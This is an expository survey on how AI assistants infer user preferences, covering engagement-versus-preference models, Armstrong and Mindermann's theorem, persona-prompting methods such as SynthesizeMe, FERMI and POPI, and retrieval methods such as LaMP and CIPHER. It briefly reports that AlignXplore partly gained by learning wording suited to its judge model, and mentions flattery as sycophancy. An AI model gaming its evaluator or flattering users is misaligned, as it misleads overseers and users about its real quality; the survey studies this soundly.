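In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question whether a choice is even an attempt to get something the person values. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably refill it, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

They model a user of an online platform as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item and, with probability p, moves straight on to the next. The reflective self weighs up whether to stay. It decides whether to open the app at all, but can leave only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, until it has had enough; the chance that it still wants more after any item is q. Time spent on an item could have gone to something else worth W. The expected session length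 T and the expected benefit S to the reflective self are then

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each covers the items that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the items that the user consumes after that. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no impulsive behaviour (p = 0), the user views five items on average and gains 5. The platform can now lengthen the session in two ways:

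| Change to the content | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| It stays interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| It is harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the session length, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other reduces it to zero. A platform that sees only session length can't tell which change occurred. If it pushes p any higher, the user's reflective self decides that the app isn't worth opening, and engagement drops from its maximum to zero. In this model, a platform that raises engagement purely by making its content harder to put down reaches maximum engagement exactly where users gain nothing, even if the platform only wants to make them happy.

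In this deliberately simple model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so whether people come back should be better evidence for the platform than how long they stay. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that content that appeals to impulse can be good for the user, so long sessions aren't a bad sign in themselves. For an assistant, the content that appeals to impulse might be flattery, a form of sycophancy.

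In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement and stated preference diverge. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like each tweet.

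Overall, participants rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets, and the algorithm's were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preference differ, at least for politics. The overall result is less negative than the paper's discussion suggests, since people did like the algorithm's choices a little better, although the gain was very small for so much behavioural data.

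Ranking by stated preferences also had side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote, since there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half had been picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

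### Preferences or mistakes?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Most people would agree, but this is an assumption about the user that the platform could not infer from its logs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). The theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The manager's weekly edits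 therefore fit all of these explanations:

- She wants short bullets and edits sensibly.
- She wants long paragraphs and reliably does the opposite of what would get them.
- She doesn't care, and edits out of habit.

The three predict next Friday's edit equally well, but they have different implications for what the assistant should write. More data can't help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows how the person behaves in every situation.

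Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning the sensible explanation into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, one on what she wants and one on how she pursues it. The habit explanation needs only a description of what she does. They also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than these absurd ones, since it must specify how strong each bias is. This last claim is a conjecture and may be wrong, because the shortest way to describe a person's behaviour may be to describe their aims and biases. Even then, the absurd explanations would be only a few lines longer, so simplicity would give little reason to reject them.

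The theorem is less limiting than it sounds. People infer each other's wishes all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A system can have such assumptions too. The likelihoods in the worked example already included the assumption that people usually edit text towards what they want.

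What a system infers from behaviour depends on what it assumes about people's mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The noisy-choice model treats errors as random, so it can't represent somebody who always underestimates how long things take. A system using it might infer that the student likes missing deadlines. The researchers tried to learn a person's biases from data, assuming that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the system knows the goals in some of the tasks. In tests with simulated people moving around a grid, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. However, the neural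 network they used to imitate planning was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating an irrational person as rational can give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. With the right model of their irrationality, though, the person's mistakes provide extra information about what they want.

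Even the standard assumption can work well when people's aims are fairly obvious. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Drivers mainly want to arrive soon, and the data covered many of them. An assistant modelling one manager's taste in summaries has data from only one person, whose aims are less obvious.

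The system can, however, ask the user what she prefers. Her answer is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies to it, but assuming that people usually answer such questions honestly is much safer than guessing why they deleted a paragraph. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, in which a language model looks at sample tasks, finds the features on which the options differ, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks only about those the user hasn't yet settled. It then writes the answers up as rules. The choice of question matters a good deal. On AmbiK, one of three sets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR chose the preferred option 83% of the time, compared with 64% for a system that asked open-ended questions and 50% for a model with no information about the user.

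A single ambiguous or misleading answer can overwrite a set of rules that was working well, so Hyk and Saisubramanian's CLIPR adopts a revised set only if it does at least as well as the old one on the decisions made since the last revision. This check requires the user to accept each decision or name the right one, which users seldom do. In the experiments, the researchers took these verdicts from the datasets' answer keys instead.

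## How does a language model infer preferences from its prompt?

An assistant can't interrupt every task with a question, so it usually has to rely on the user's past choices. A frozen language model can infer preferences from a record of those choices if the record fits in its prompt. Developers set this up in three main ways, which differ in when the model infers the preferences and whether anything checks the inference.

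### Three prompts for one manager

The simplest prompt contains raw past examples:

> Here are two drafts by an assistant, each followed by the version the user sent. Draft 1: [three paragraphs]. Sent: [four bullet points]. Draft 2: [two paragraphs]. Sent: [five bullet points]. Summarise the new report for this user.

Every request includes the full text of the examples. If the summary is bad, nobody can tell whether the model inferred the wrong preferences from the examples or didn't use them.

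Alternatively, the model can write a persona before the next request arrives:

> Here are two drafts by an assistant, each followed by the version the user sent. [The same examples.] Describe in one sentence what this user wants from a summary.

The system then puts that sentence in later prompts and leaves the examples out. This takes little compute, and people can read the sentence, but a wrong guess affects every later summary, and any detail the sentence omits is lost. *EpiPersona* (2026) also has a language model infer a persona from each choice, but stores it as a list of numbers, which people can't read.

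The third kind of prompt asks for explanations that a program can test:

> The user saw summary A [three paragraphs] and summary B [four bullet points]. Suggest up to three things she might care about, then say which summary she would prefer.

The prompt leaves out the user's actual choice. A program compares the model's prediction with that choice, discards reasoning that led to a wrong prediction, and tests the rest on the user's other choices. This testing matters because language models can explain almost any choice. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) describes a prompt that asks for a persona who would prefer one response to another, and the same prompt also produces a persona for the response that people rejected. If a model can invent a believable persona for either response, a believable explanation is very weak evidence about the real user.

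### SynthesizeMe, step by step

Ryan and colleagues built SynthesizeMe on this idea of testing explanations. Suppose the manager has chosen between two summaries 20 times. SynthesizeMe sorts the pairs by date, generates explanations from the first ten, and selects among those explanations using the next four, the validation pairs. The last six are for the final test. SynthesizeMe therefore works from 14 pairs, near the top of the 5 to 15 that Ryan and colleagues consider typical.

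1. **Guess.** For each of the first ten pairs, the model reads the request and both summaries, speculates about the user and predicts her choice. It knows nothing else about her.
2. **Discard.** A program deletes the reasoning wherever the prediction was wrong. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the pairs, puts each surviving set of explanations in a prompt, and keeps the set that best predicts the four validation choices.
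3. **Write a persona.** In a single call, the model turns the surviving explanations and their pairs into a persona.
4. **Select examples.** The program repeats the guessing and discarding with the persona in the prompt. After ten more attempts, it keeps the past choices, with their explanations, that best predict the validation pairs.
5. **Check.** The finished prompt contains the persona and the selected examples. The model uses it to predict the six choices that played no part in the earlier steps.

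The procedure can work with so few pairs because it doesn't train a model on the manager's data. The language model has already learned a lot about what kinds of people like what kinds of text, so a handful of choices only has to indicate which kind of person the manager is. SynthesizeMe also uses other people's choices to improve the instructions for step 3. An optimiser tries different instructions and scores each by how well the resulting personas predict those choices. The instruction it found for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was to imagine being a detective investigating "eerie and surreal events". Ryan and colleagues ran this search only on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, but the instructions also worked on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models.

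Showing the model more of a user's choices helps if they cover different subjects. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional pair between 2 and 15, and five pairs were enough to beat a prompt with no information about the user. Accuracy did not rise steadily on PRISM. Its users had at most six conversations each, so extra pairs mostly came from the same conversations.

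A perfect score in the validation step means little, because it rests on so few pairs. The median Chatbot Arena user in the experiments had seven pairs, which leaves one or two for validation. If all ten sets of explanations predicted choices no better than independent coin flips, the chance that at least one would predict two validation choices perfectly is 1 − (3/4)^10, or 94%. With four validation pairs, it is still 48%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real sets of explanations overlap.

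Step 2 also discards some of the most informative evidence. When the model first guesses, it can rely only on what people generally like. If the manager makes an unusual choice, the model will probably predict it wrongly, and the program will delete the reasoning for a pair that shows how her preferences differ from other people's. This could affect many pairs, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 43% of the Chatbot Arena choices wrong without user information. Some of these pairs may return in step 4, when the model guesses using the persona, and the prompt can also include up to four past choices without reasoning.

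The persona may not contribute much. With the 70-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena, the selected examples alone gave 62.0% accuracy, and adding the persona didn't change that. The persona alone gave 53.7%, below the 56.7% with no user information, though each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The 8-billion-parameter model benefited from personas when it used the instruction found with the larger model. It scored 59.2% with the persona alone, up from 53.7% with no user information, and 61.6% with both persona and examples. Ryan and colleagues think that examples contain nuances that a persona leaves out.

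### Learning from wrong predictions

An earlier method, FERMI, treats wrong predictions as the most useful part of the evidence. Kim and Yang (2025), in *Few-shot Personalization of LLMs with Mis-aligned Responses*, start from a user's previous answers to survey questions, about 20 per person, and search for a prompt that makes a frozen model give the same answers. They write the score of a prompt p as

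s(p) = (1/N) · Σ s(aᵢ, âᵢ(p)),

where aᵢ is the user's answer to question i, âᵢ(p) is the model's answer when given prompt p, and N is the number of questions. For multiple-choice questions, s(p) is simply the share of answers that match.

FERMI keeps the five best prompts so far in a memory, with their scores and the questions each got wrong. A second model reads this memory and writes four new prompts, and FERMI repeats the cycle ten times. In the manager's case, the prompt "She likes short summaries" might score 70% and fail whenever she rejected a short paragraph for a slightly longer list. Those failures give the second model a reason to add "in bullet points", while the score alone would show only that the prompt needs work.

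In the FERMI experiments, GPT-4 wrote the prompts and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 62.8% of the time with no user information and 71.1% with prompts from OPRO, an earlier optimiser that is given only scores. Giving the optimiser the wrong answers as well raised this to 73.7%. Two smaller changes, one of which picks the final prompt that suits each new question, raised it to 74.8%. But each "user" in this test was a whole country, represented by its most common answers. On OpinionQA, which has individual respondents, FERMI reached 54.6% and OPRO 50.2%.

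Kim and Yang also found that the form of the evidence affects accuracy. When they gave GPT-3.5 all 20 previous answers as a list, accuracy fell to 56.3%, lower than when they gave it none. Rewriting the same answers as a few sentences of instructions raised it to 66.4%. The drop may be due more to GPT-3.5 than to raw examples, since current models handle long lists of examples far better.

Kim and Yang released FERMI in June 2024, and it is now mainly of historical interest. When *PersonaEdit* (2026) reproduced it, FERMI did worse than the other personalisation methods. Its optimised prompts sometimes failed to keep the model to the listed options, so the model wrote long answers that the scoring program couldn't match. The new test also had much more data per user than FERMI was designed for. A prompt that scores well on 16 multiple-choice questions may fit the format of the test as well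 as the person's views. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) uses failures more directly, by adding the model's failed attempts to the user's prompt and explaining what was wrong with them. An LLM judge preferred the resulting emails, essays and news articles to those of the previous best method in up to 91.5% of comparisons.

*PREDICT* (2024) improved the explanations. The model first writes its own answer to a task the user has already done, using the preferences it has inferred so far. It then compares this answer with the user's version and revises the preferences to account for the differences, up to three times. If the model already writes short summaries for the manager but she still turns them into bullets, it only has to explain the bullets, which is a narrower question than what she likes in general.

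PREDICT also splits each preference into components and tests them on several of the user's examples. Suppose the model infers that the manager wants "short, bulleted summaries without staffing news", but she keeps the staffing news in the next report. A program that tests the whole statement must either reject it and lose two correct preferences or accept it with the mistake. A program that tests each component separately keeps "short" and "bulleted" and rejects only "no staffing news". Splitting still can't show which feature the user prefers when the features always occur together.

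### Training the model that draws the inference

These methods all use a general-purpose model to infer preferences, without training it to do so. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one language model, shared by all users, to read a user's history and write a short summary of their preferences. A second model, the generator, reads the summary and answers the request.

Since nobody has a list of ideal summaries to train on, POPI scores each summary by its effect on the generator. Write s for the user's history, z for the summary, x for a request, and y₊ and y₋ for the answers that the user preferred and rejected. The loss is

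ℓ = −log σ(β · [log(π(y₊ | x, z) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x, z) / π₀(y₋ | x))]).

Here π is the probability that the generator gives to an answer when it has the summary, π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it without the summary, and β is a scaling constant. This is the loss used in direct preference optimisation, with a summary added. A summary that has no effect leaves both ratios at 1, and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If the summary "wants bullet points" raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 6 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 4, then with β = 0.1 the term inside σ is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. A summary that is true but doesn't help separate the two answers does not reduce the loss.

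The summariser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes eight summaries for each user, each summary receives −ℓ as its reward, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helps keep the summaries readable. Chen and colleagues keep the generator frozen during this stage and can train it afterwards on the finished summaries.

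They tested POPI on four datasets. ELIX contains science explanations for five levels of education, Review contains media reviews that differ in sentiment and conciseness, Roleplay contains conversations with users who have varied, complex personas, and AlignX contains forum discussions. The first three include each test user's true persona. For these, the summariser saw four preference pairs per user, or eight in Roleplay. A frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote each personalised answer and another answer without any user information. GPT-4o, which was told the true persona, compared the two. The table gives the share of comparisons that the personalised answer won, with the length of the added text in tokens (words or parts of words) in brackets.

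| Added to the prompt | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw preference pairs | 49.3% (3,175) | 53.5% (3,049) | 35.3% (3,021) |
| Summary by the untrained model | 47.4% (536) | 57.7% (535) | 39.4% (529) |
| Summary by POPI | 63.8% (53) | 81.0% (321) | 55.4% (200) |

Only POPI's summaries clearly helped on ELIX, and they were about a sixtieth of the length of the raw pairs. Brevity doesn't explain the improvement, because when Chen and colleagues told the untrained model to write summaries of about 79 tokens, the win rate stayed at 47.5%. ELIX is a fairly easy case, however, since a summary mainly has to pick the right one of five education levels. For a user with a child persona, POPI's summary included "child-centric language and simple definitions". The gain was small on Roleplay, which is closer to the variety of real users.

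The summaries also worked with eight other frozen models that were not used in training. On Review, they beat the raw pairs and the untrained model's summaries with all eight. On ELIX, POPI won 70.8% of comparisons on average and the raw pairs 63.1%, but much of that gap comes from the smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which won only 27.2% with the raw pairs. DeepSeek-R1 did better with the raw pairs (79.4%) than with POPI's summaries (70.9%), and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with either. These were strong models in 2025, and today's are much stronger. A strong enough model may not need another model's summary, in which case POPI's main advantage would be using fewer tokens.

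AlignXplore, a 7-billion-parameter model from May 2025, learns to reason at length about a user's choices before it describes the user's preferences. Its developers call this extended inductive reasoning, because the model has to draw a general rule from a few cases. It reads four preference pairs and writes a chain of reasoning and then a preference description. A separate judge model then reads the description and two new answers. AlignXplore earns a reward of 1 if its output has the required format and the judge gives the higher probability to the answer the user preferred, and 0 otherwise.

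Training has two stages. A stronger model first writes reasoning and descriptions for about 4,000 cases, and AlignXplore learns to imitate those that led the judge to the right answer. Reinforcement learning on another 7,000 cases follows. On the main test set, where guessing gives 50%, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on what it read:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The four raw pairs | 50.3% |
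| Description by AlignXplore's starting model | 57.6% |
| Description by AlignXplore | 65.3% |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1, about 100 times larger | 70.5% |
| The user's true preferences | 64.6% |

AlignXplore's guesses did slightly better than the true preferences, probably because AlignXplore had learned wording that suited the judge, a small Qwen model. When DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, the true preferences gave 79.0% and AlignXplore's descriptions 67.6%. AlignXplore's descriptions still beat the starting model's, so training clearly improved them, but part of the gain on the original test probably came from wording that suited the Qwen judge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that POPI's objective allows the same thing.

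AlignXplore also tried training without a judge, using a reward based on how the description changed the probabilities of the two answers. Accuracy was lower, at 61.7%, and the reward stayed near chance during training. The paper attributes this to features such as length and fluency, which affect an answer's probability whatever the user prefers. POPI learned from almost the same quantity and did well on ELIX and Review. The results may differ because POPI's reward reflects the size of the change, while AlignXplore's recorded only its direction, but the two also used different data.

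*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) presents a successor, AlignXplore+, which can update an old summary from new interactions without rereading the whole history. Its training rewards summaries that remain useful after such updates.

### When the instruction learns nothing about users

POPI and AlignXplore change the parameters of the model that interprets the history. It takes less compute to leave the model frozen and improve the instruction that tells it how to write a persona, as SynthesizeMe does in step 3. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, September 2026) reported no gain from this.

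MUSE, a method developed by Byrne and colleagues, searches for one instruction that works for all users, starting from a hand-written version. A frozen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses the instruction to write personas for a few training users and then tries to predict how those users labelled other items. The same model then rewrites the instruction based on the mistakes. MUSE keeps a rewrite if it does no worse on those users, and after many rounds it selects the version with the highest average score on 30 further users. The researchers then tested this version on 200 new users. The tasks were to predict which of 15 categories a user would assign to a news article and what rating, from 1 to 5, a user would give a product.

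| Method | News: accuracy | Ratings: average error |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Persona from another user's history | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Persona, hand-written instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Persona, optimised instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Persona, instruction optimised on mismatched users | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 relevant past examples, no persona | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The hand-written instruction did slightly better than the optimised one on both tasks, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Personas clearly helped with news, so the model was learning something from users' histories, but optimising the instruction didn't make it any better at this. For ratings, raw examples worked far better than any persona, probably because a description such as "a fairly strict reviewer" doesn't show what this person would give four stars rather than three.

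To find out why the optimisation failed, Byrne and colleagues ran it again with the histories mixed up. Each training user's persona came from someone else's history, but MUSE still scored it on the original user's labels. This mismatched run could not teach MUSE how to infer a person's preferences from their history, but it could still produce general improvements to the instruction, such as a clearer format or a reminder to ignore short-term fluctuations. The resulting instruction was not significantly worse at test than the one from the normal run. So even if the normal run had beaten the hand-written instruction, that alone would not have shown that MUSE had learned anything about adapting to users.

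Byrne and colleagues also measured the training objective directly. They used the optimised instruction to write personas for the 30 validation users, first from their own histories and then from other people's. The average score fell only from 0.833 to 0.800 on news and from 0.896 to 0.883 on ratings. Because the score depends so little on whose history is used, it gives the optimiser very little signal for finding instructions that make good use of the right one. They call this meta-objective collapse, and argue that no optimiser could learn to adapt to users from such an objective.

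That conclusion is too strong for the data. The check covered only two predictions for each of 30 users, or 60 per task. On news, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of using a user's own history instead of a random user's runs from −5.0 to +11.7 percentage points. That interval includes the benefit of about 8 points found at test with 200 users, where personas written with a standard hand-written instruction scored 74.5% from users' own histories and 66.5% from a random user's. On ratings, the difference at test is about 0.03 on the objective's scale, which also lies inside the interval from the small check. The objective probably does depend on whose history the model reads, but 30 users are too few to show it reliably. They are also too few for choosing between instructions. The version with the best validation score on news, 87.2%, scored only 75.5% at test.

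MUSE shows why a gain over an unpersonalised model isn't enough to establish that an optimiser has learned to interpret people. Its comparisons with the hand-written version and the mismatched histories take little effort to run, and would be just as useful for testing a trained summariser. But MUSE had 40 training users, one frozen model and two prediction tasks, whereas POPI trained its summariser on at least 20,000 users per dataset, so MUSE doesn't show that optimised instructions can never transfer between users.

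A related test of AlignXplore reversed every choice in both the histories and the test pairs. If a model ignored the history and relied on popular taste, its accuracy would flip, for example from 65% to 35%. AlignXplore's accuracy fell only from 65.3% to 62.1%, so it was evidently using the choices in the history. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B, writing descriptions from the same pairs, fell from 56.3% to 47.3%, which suggests that much of its apparent skill came from relying on popular taste.

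## How does retrieval select the relevant part of a user's history?

Most of the methods described so far use four to twenty choices per user, few enough for a model to process them all. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a year produces hundreds or thousands of drafts, edits and messages. Early models couldn't process a history that long because they could take in only a few hundred words. Some current models can take in a million tokens at once, so the obstacle is now mostly the cost and delay of processing the history with every request.

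Irrelevant history can also mislead the model. If the manager wants bullet points in project summaries and warm prose in notes to her team, a model given her whole history may format a birthday message as bullet points. Retrieval is meant to keep irrelevant examples out of the prompt.

### Scoring past items

A retriever scores every stored item against the new request and returns the k highest-scoring items, which the system adds to the prompt. The score usually measures either shared words or similarity between embeddings.

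BM25, a formula from the 1990s, counts shared words. For each word in the request, it adds this amount to an item's score:

idf · f(c + 1) / (f + c(1 − b + b · L/L̄)).

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the item, L is the item's length, L̄ is the average length of the stored items, and b and c are constants. The factor idf is large for words that few items contain, so "staffing" adds more to the score than "the". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In an item of average length, with c = 1.2, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once and only 1.96 for one that occurs ten times.

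An embedding retriever usually compares the request's embedding, u, with each item's embedding, v, by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. An embedding retriever can match "headcount" with "staffing", which BM25 treats as different words.

### The LaMP benchmark

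*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) applied both kinds of retriever to personal histories. Each user has a profile of past inputs and outputs. In three of the benchmark's seven tasks, a model predicts a label: which of two papers a researcher cited, which of 15 tags a user gave a film, or how many stars a reviewer gave a product. In the other four, it writes a news headline, a paper's title, an email's subject line or a paraphrased tweet in the user's style. LaMP therefore measures how well a model reproduces what people did, not how much they like its answers.

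The profiles are long for the models of the time. In the product-rating task, users have an average of 188 past reviews, but FlanT5-base, which Salemi and colleagues used in most experiments, could take in only 512 tokens. They fine-tuned it to answer from a prompt that included one item from the user's profile, and varied how they chose that item. Contriever is an embedding retriever.

| Item in the prompt | Citations: accuracy | Film tags: accuracy | Ratings: average error |
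|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 46.8% | 0.275 |
| Random, from any user | 53.9% | 44.2% | 0.286 |
| Random, from this user | 59.8% | 49.7% | 0.284 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 64.9% | 52.4% | 0.258 |
| Chosen by Contriever | 68.8% | 53.6% | 0.248 |

On the citation task, about half of the gain came from using the right person's history and half from picking an item in it similar to the current input. On the rating task, using a random item from the user's own history was slightly worse than using no history, and only a similar item helped. No retriever was best on every task, and BM25 beat Contriever on email subjects and paper titles.

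Those figures are for users the model had not seen in training. Salemi and colleagues also tested whether users' older items help predict their later behaviour. In that test, taking the most recent item did about as well as using Contriever, with 69.1% against 68.8% on citations and 54.9% against 53.3% on film tags. People's interests change over time, and a recent item may reflect their current interests even if it shares little with the request.

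Embedding search was also slow at first. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) used BM25 for voice assistants because Contriever added roughly 10 to 30 seconds per request without clearly outperforming BM25 on many LaMP tasks. Searching a few hundred stored embeddings now takes a small fraction of a second.

*Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) calls LaMP "the standard testbed" for personalisation through prompts, and researchers also use it to compare retrieval with personas.

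### CIPHER: retrieving conclusions instead of evidence

A LaMP profile holds what the user wrote, so the model has to work out the user's preference anew for each request. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, store the inferred preferences instead. They call the general problem PRELUDE. In each round, a user presents a document or some notes, the assistant infers a preference and writes a draft, and the user edits it. The assistant tries to minimize the total number of tokens the user has to insert, delete or replace over all rounds. Changing "Hey Sam" to "Dear Sam" adds about 1 to this total, and rewriting a page adds several hundred.

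CIPHER is their method for this problem. It keeps the language model frozen and repeats six steps:

1. It computes an embedding of the new document or notes, finds the k most similar past ones, and takes the preference description stored with each.
2. If k is more than 1, a language model merges these descriptions into one short phrase that covers the most common preferences among them.
3. The assistant writes a draft with this phrase in its prompt.
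4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER counts the changed tokens.
5. If the count is above a set threshold, a language model compares the draft with the edited version and writes a short phrase that explains the difference. If the count is at or below the threshold, CIPHER keeps the phrase from step 2.
6. It stores the phrase with the embedding from step 1.

Suppose the manager also uses the assistant for email. She writes informally to friends and formally to colleagues. CIPHER has stored ten of her emails, eight to friends and two to colleagues, and she now asks for an email to a colleague about missing sales figures. These are the three highest similarity scores:

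| Stored email | Stored preference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| To a colleague, about budget figures | Formal, with a full greeting | 0.81 |
| To a colleague, about moving a meeting | Formal, with a polite closing | 0.74 |
| To a friend, about the cost of a trip | Informal, no greeting | 0.58 |

The other seven emails, all to friends, score lower. With k = 2, CIPHER merges the two formal descriptions and writes a formal email. If it merged all ten, "informal" would outnumber "formal" by eight to two, and her colleague would get a chatty note with no greeting. Even k = 5 fails here, because three of the five closest emails went to friends. The best k depends on how many relevant items the store holds, which isn't known in advance.

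When a user makes only a small edit to a draft, CIPHER treats this as confirmation of the preference description it used and stores that description again under the new context. It doesn't infer a new description because a language model asked to explain an almost unchanged draft tends to answer that the user has no preference, and storing that answer would discard a description that had just worked. But if a manager sends a chatty draft to a colleague unedited because she is late for a meeting, CIPHER records "informal" as her preference for that kind of email, and later searches will find it.

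### CIPHER against a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, for 200 rounds each. The summaries covered five kinds of document, and the user had a different hidden preference for each. For example, the user wanted brief bullet points for Wikipedia articles and questions and answers for film reviews. The emails covered four kinds of notes. The user wanted an informal email with no closing for a personal problem, and a structured one with a professional greeting for a paper summary. The researchers never told the assistant which kind of document it had.

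GPT-4 simulated the user. It first decided whether a draft fitted the hidden preference and rewrote the draft only if it did not. This first step was necessary because GPT-4 always changed something when asked directly to edit a draft.

They also had GPT-4 write the drafts, and compared CIPHER with these alternatives:

- no learning at all
- one preference for everything, inferred from the first five rounds
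- one preference for everything, inferred again each round from all past edits
- the five most similar past edits in the prompt, with or without an instruction to state the preference before writing
- the true preference in the prompt, which shows the best result that any inference could achieve

The table gives the total edit cost, averaged over three runs, and how often the inferred preference was right. An inferred preference counted as right if its wording was closer to the true preference for that kind of document than to the preferences for the other kinds. Guessing would be right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails. All the rows with retrieval use k = 5 and the MPNET embedding model.

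| Method | Summaries: edit cost | Summaries: right | Emails: edit cost | Emails: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One preference, first five rounds | 65,218 | 22% | 24,562 | 26% |
| One preference, all edits | 57,915 | 23% | 26,852 | 24% |
| Similar past edits | 38,560 | – | 32,405 | – |
| Similar past edits, preference stated first | 40,747 | 23% | 24,292 | 30% |
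| CIPHER | 32,974 | 48% | 10,058 | 47% |
| True preference | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 32% on summaries and 68% on emails. With BERT as the embedding model, the reduction on emails was 73%. On summaries, using a single preference for all documents, which is the error in the example of the ten emails, was worse than no learning. CIPHER also needed far fewer tokens than the methods that put past edits in the prompt, because a phrase is much shorter than two versions of a document. On summaries, it used about 300,000 tokens, compared with about 800,000 for those with no stated preference.

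The comparison with past edits may be unfair for emails. The printed prompt for those methods introduces the example emails as summaries of an article. If the experiment used that wording, it probably confused the model.

The preferences CIPHER inferred were wrong about half the time, and its summaries still needed five times as much editing as summaries written with the true preference. Gao and colleagues found that most failures on summaries came from step 5. The model often failed to infer that the user wanted brevity, or that a story should address the reader as "you". The prompt for that step calls only for preferences that are "widely used", which may have made unusual answers less likely. Merging made the descriptions even vaguer, for example by reducing "second-person narrative" to "narrative".

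Retrieval worked well on summaries, where 76% of the retrieved items came from the right kind of document. On emails, the reported figure is only 25%, no better than chance with four kinds of notes. This figure may be an error. If retrieval had ignored the kind of notes, the inferred preferences should also have been right about 25% of the time, but they were right 47% of the time. Notes about personal problems should also be easy to tell apart from notes about academic papers.

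Only two small tests, both on summaries, involved people. In the first, seven evaluators from the researchers' network were told which preference to assume, and they favoured CIPHER over the method that used similar past edits in 73% of 15 comparisons. In the second, three other people edited 20 outputs towards preferences that were not their own. They left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged, compared with 77% of those written using the true preference.

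Researchers have since changed most parts of the 2024 method CIPHER. PREDICT, described above, improves the inference in step 5. Other methods use edits as training data, and the CUPID benchmark tests whether models can tell which preference fits which context. Researchers have worked most actively on the search in step 1.

### When similar items don't help

Similarity scores mostly reflect what a text is about, but a preference may depend on something else, such as who will read it. Suppose the manager asks for an email inviting a colleague to a weekend hike. The most similar stored emails will be the ones about hiking, which all went to friends, so CIPHER will suggest an informal style. The recipient determines the style but may be only one word in the request. In the experiment, CIPHER sometimes made a similar mistake by retrieving preferences for film reviews or news articles when the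 text was a Wikipedia article on a subject close to films or the news.

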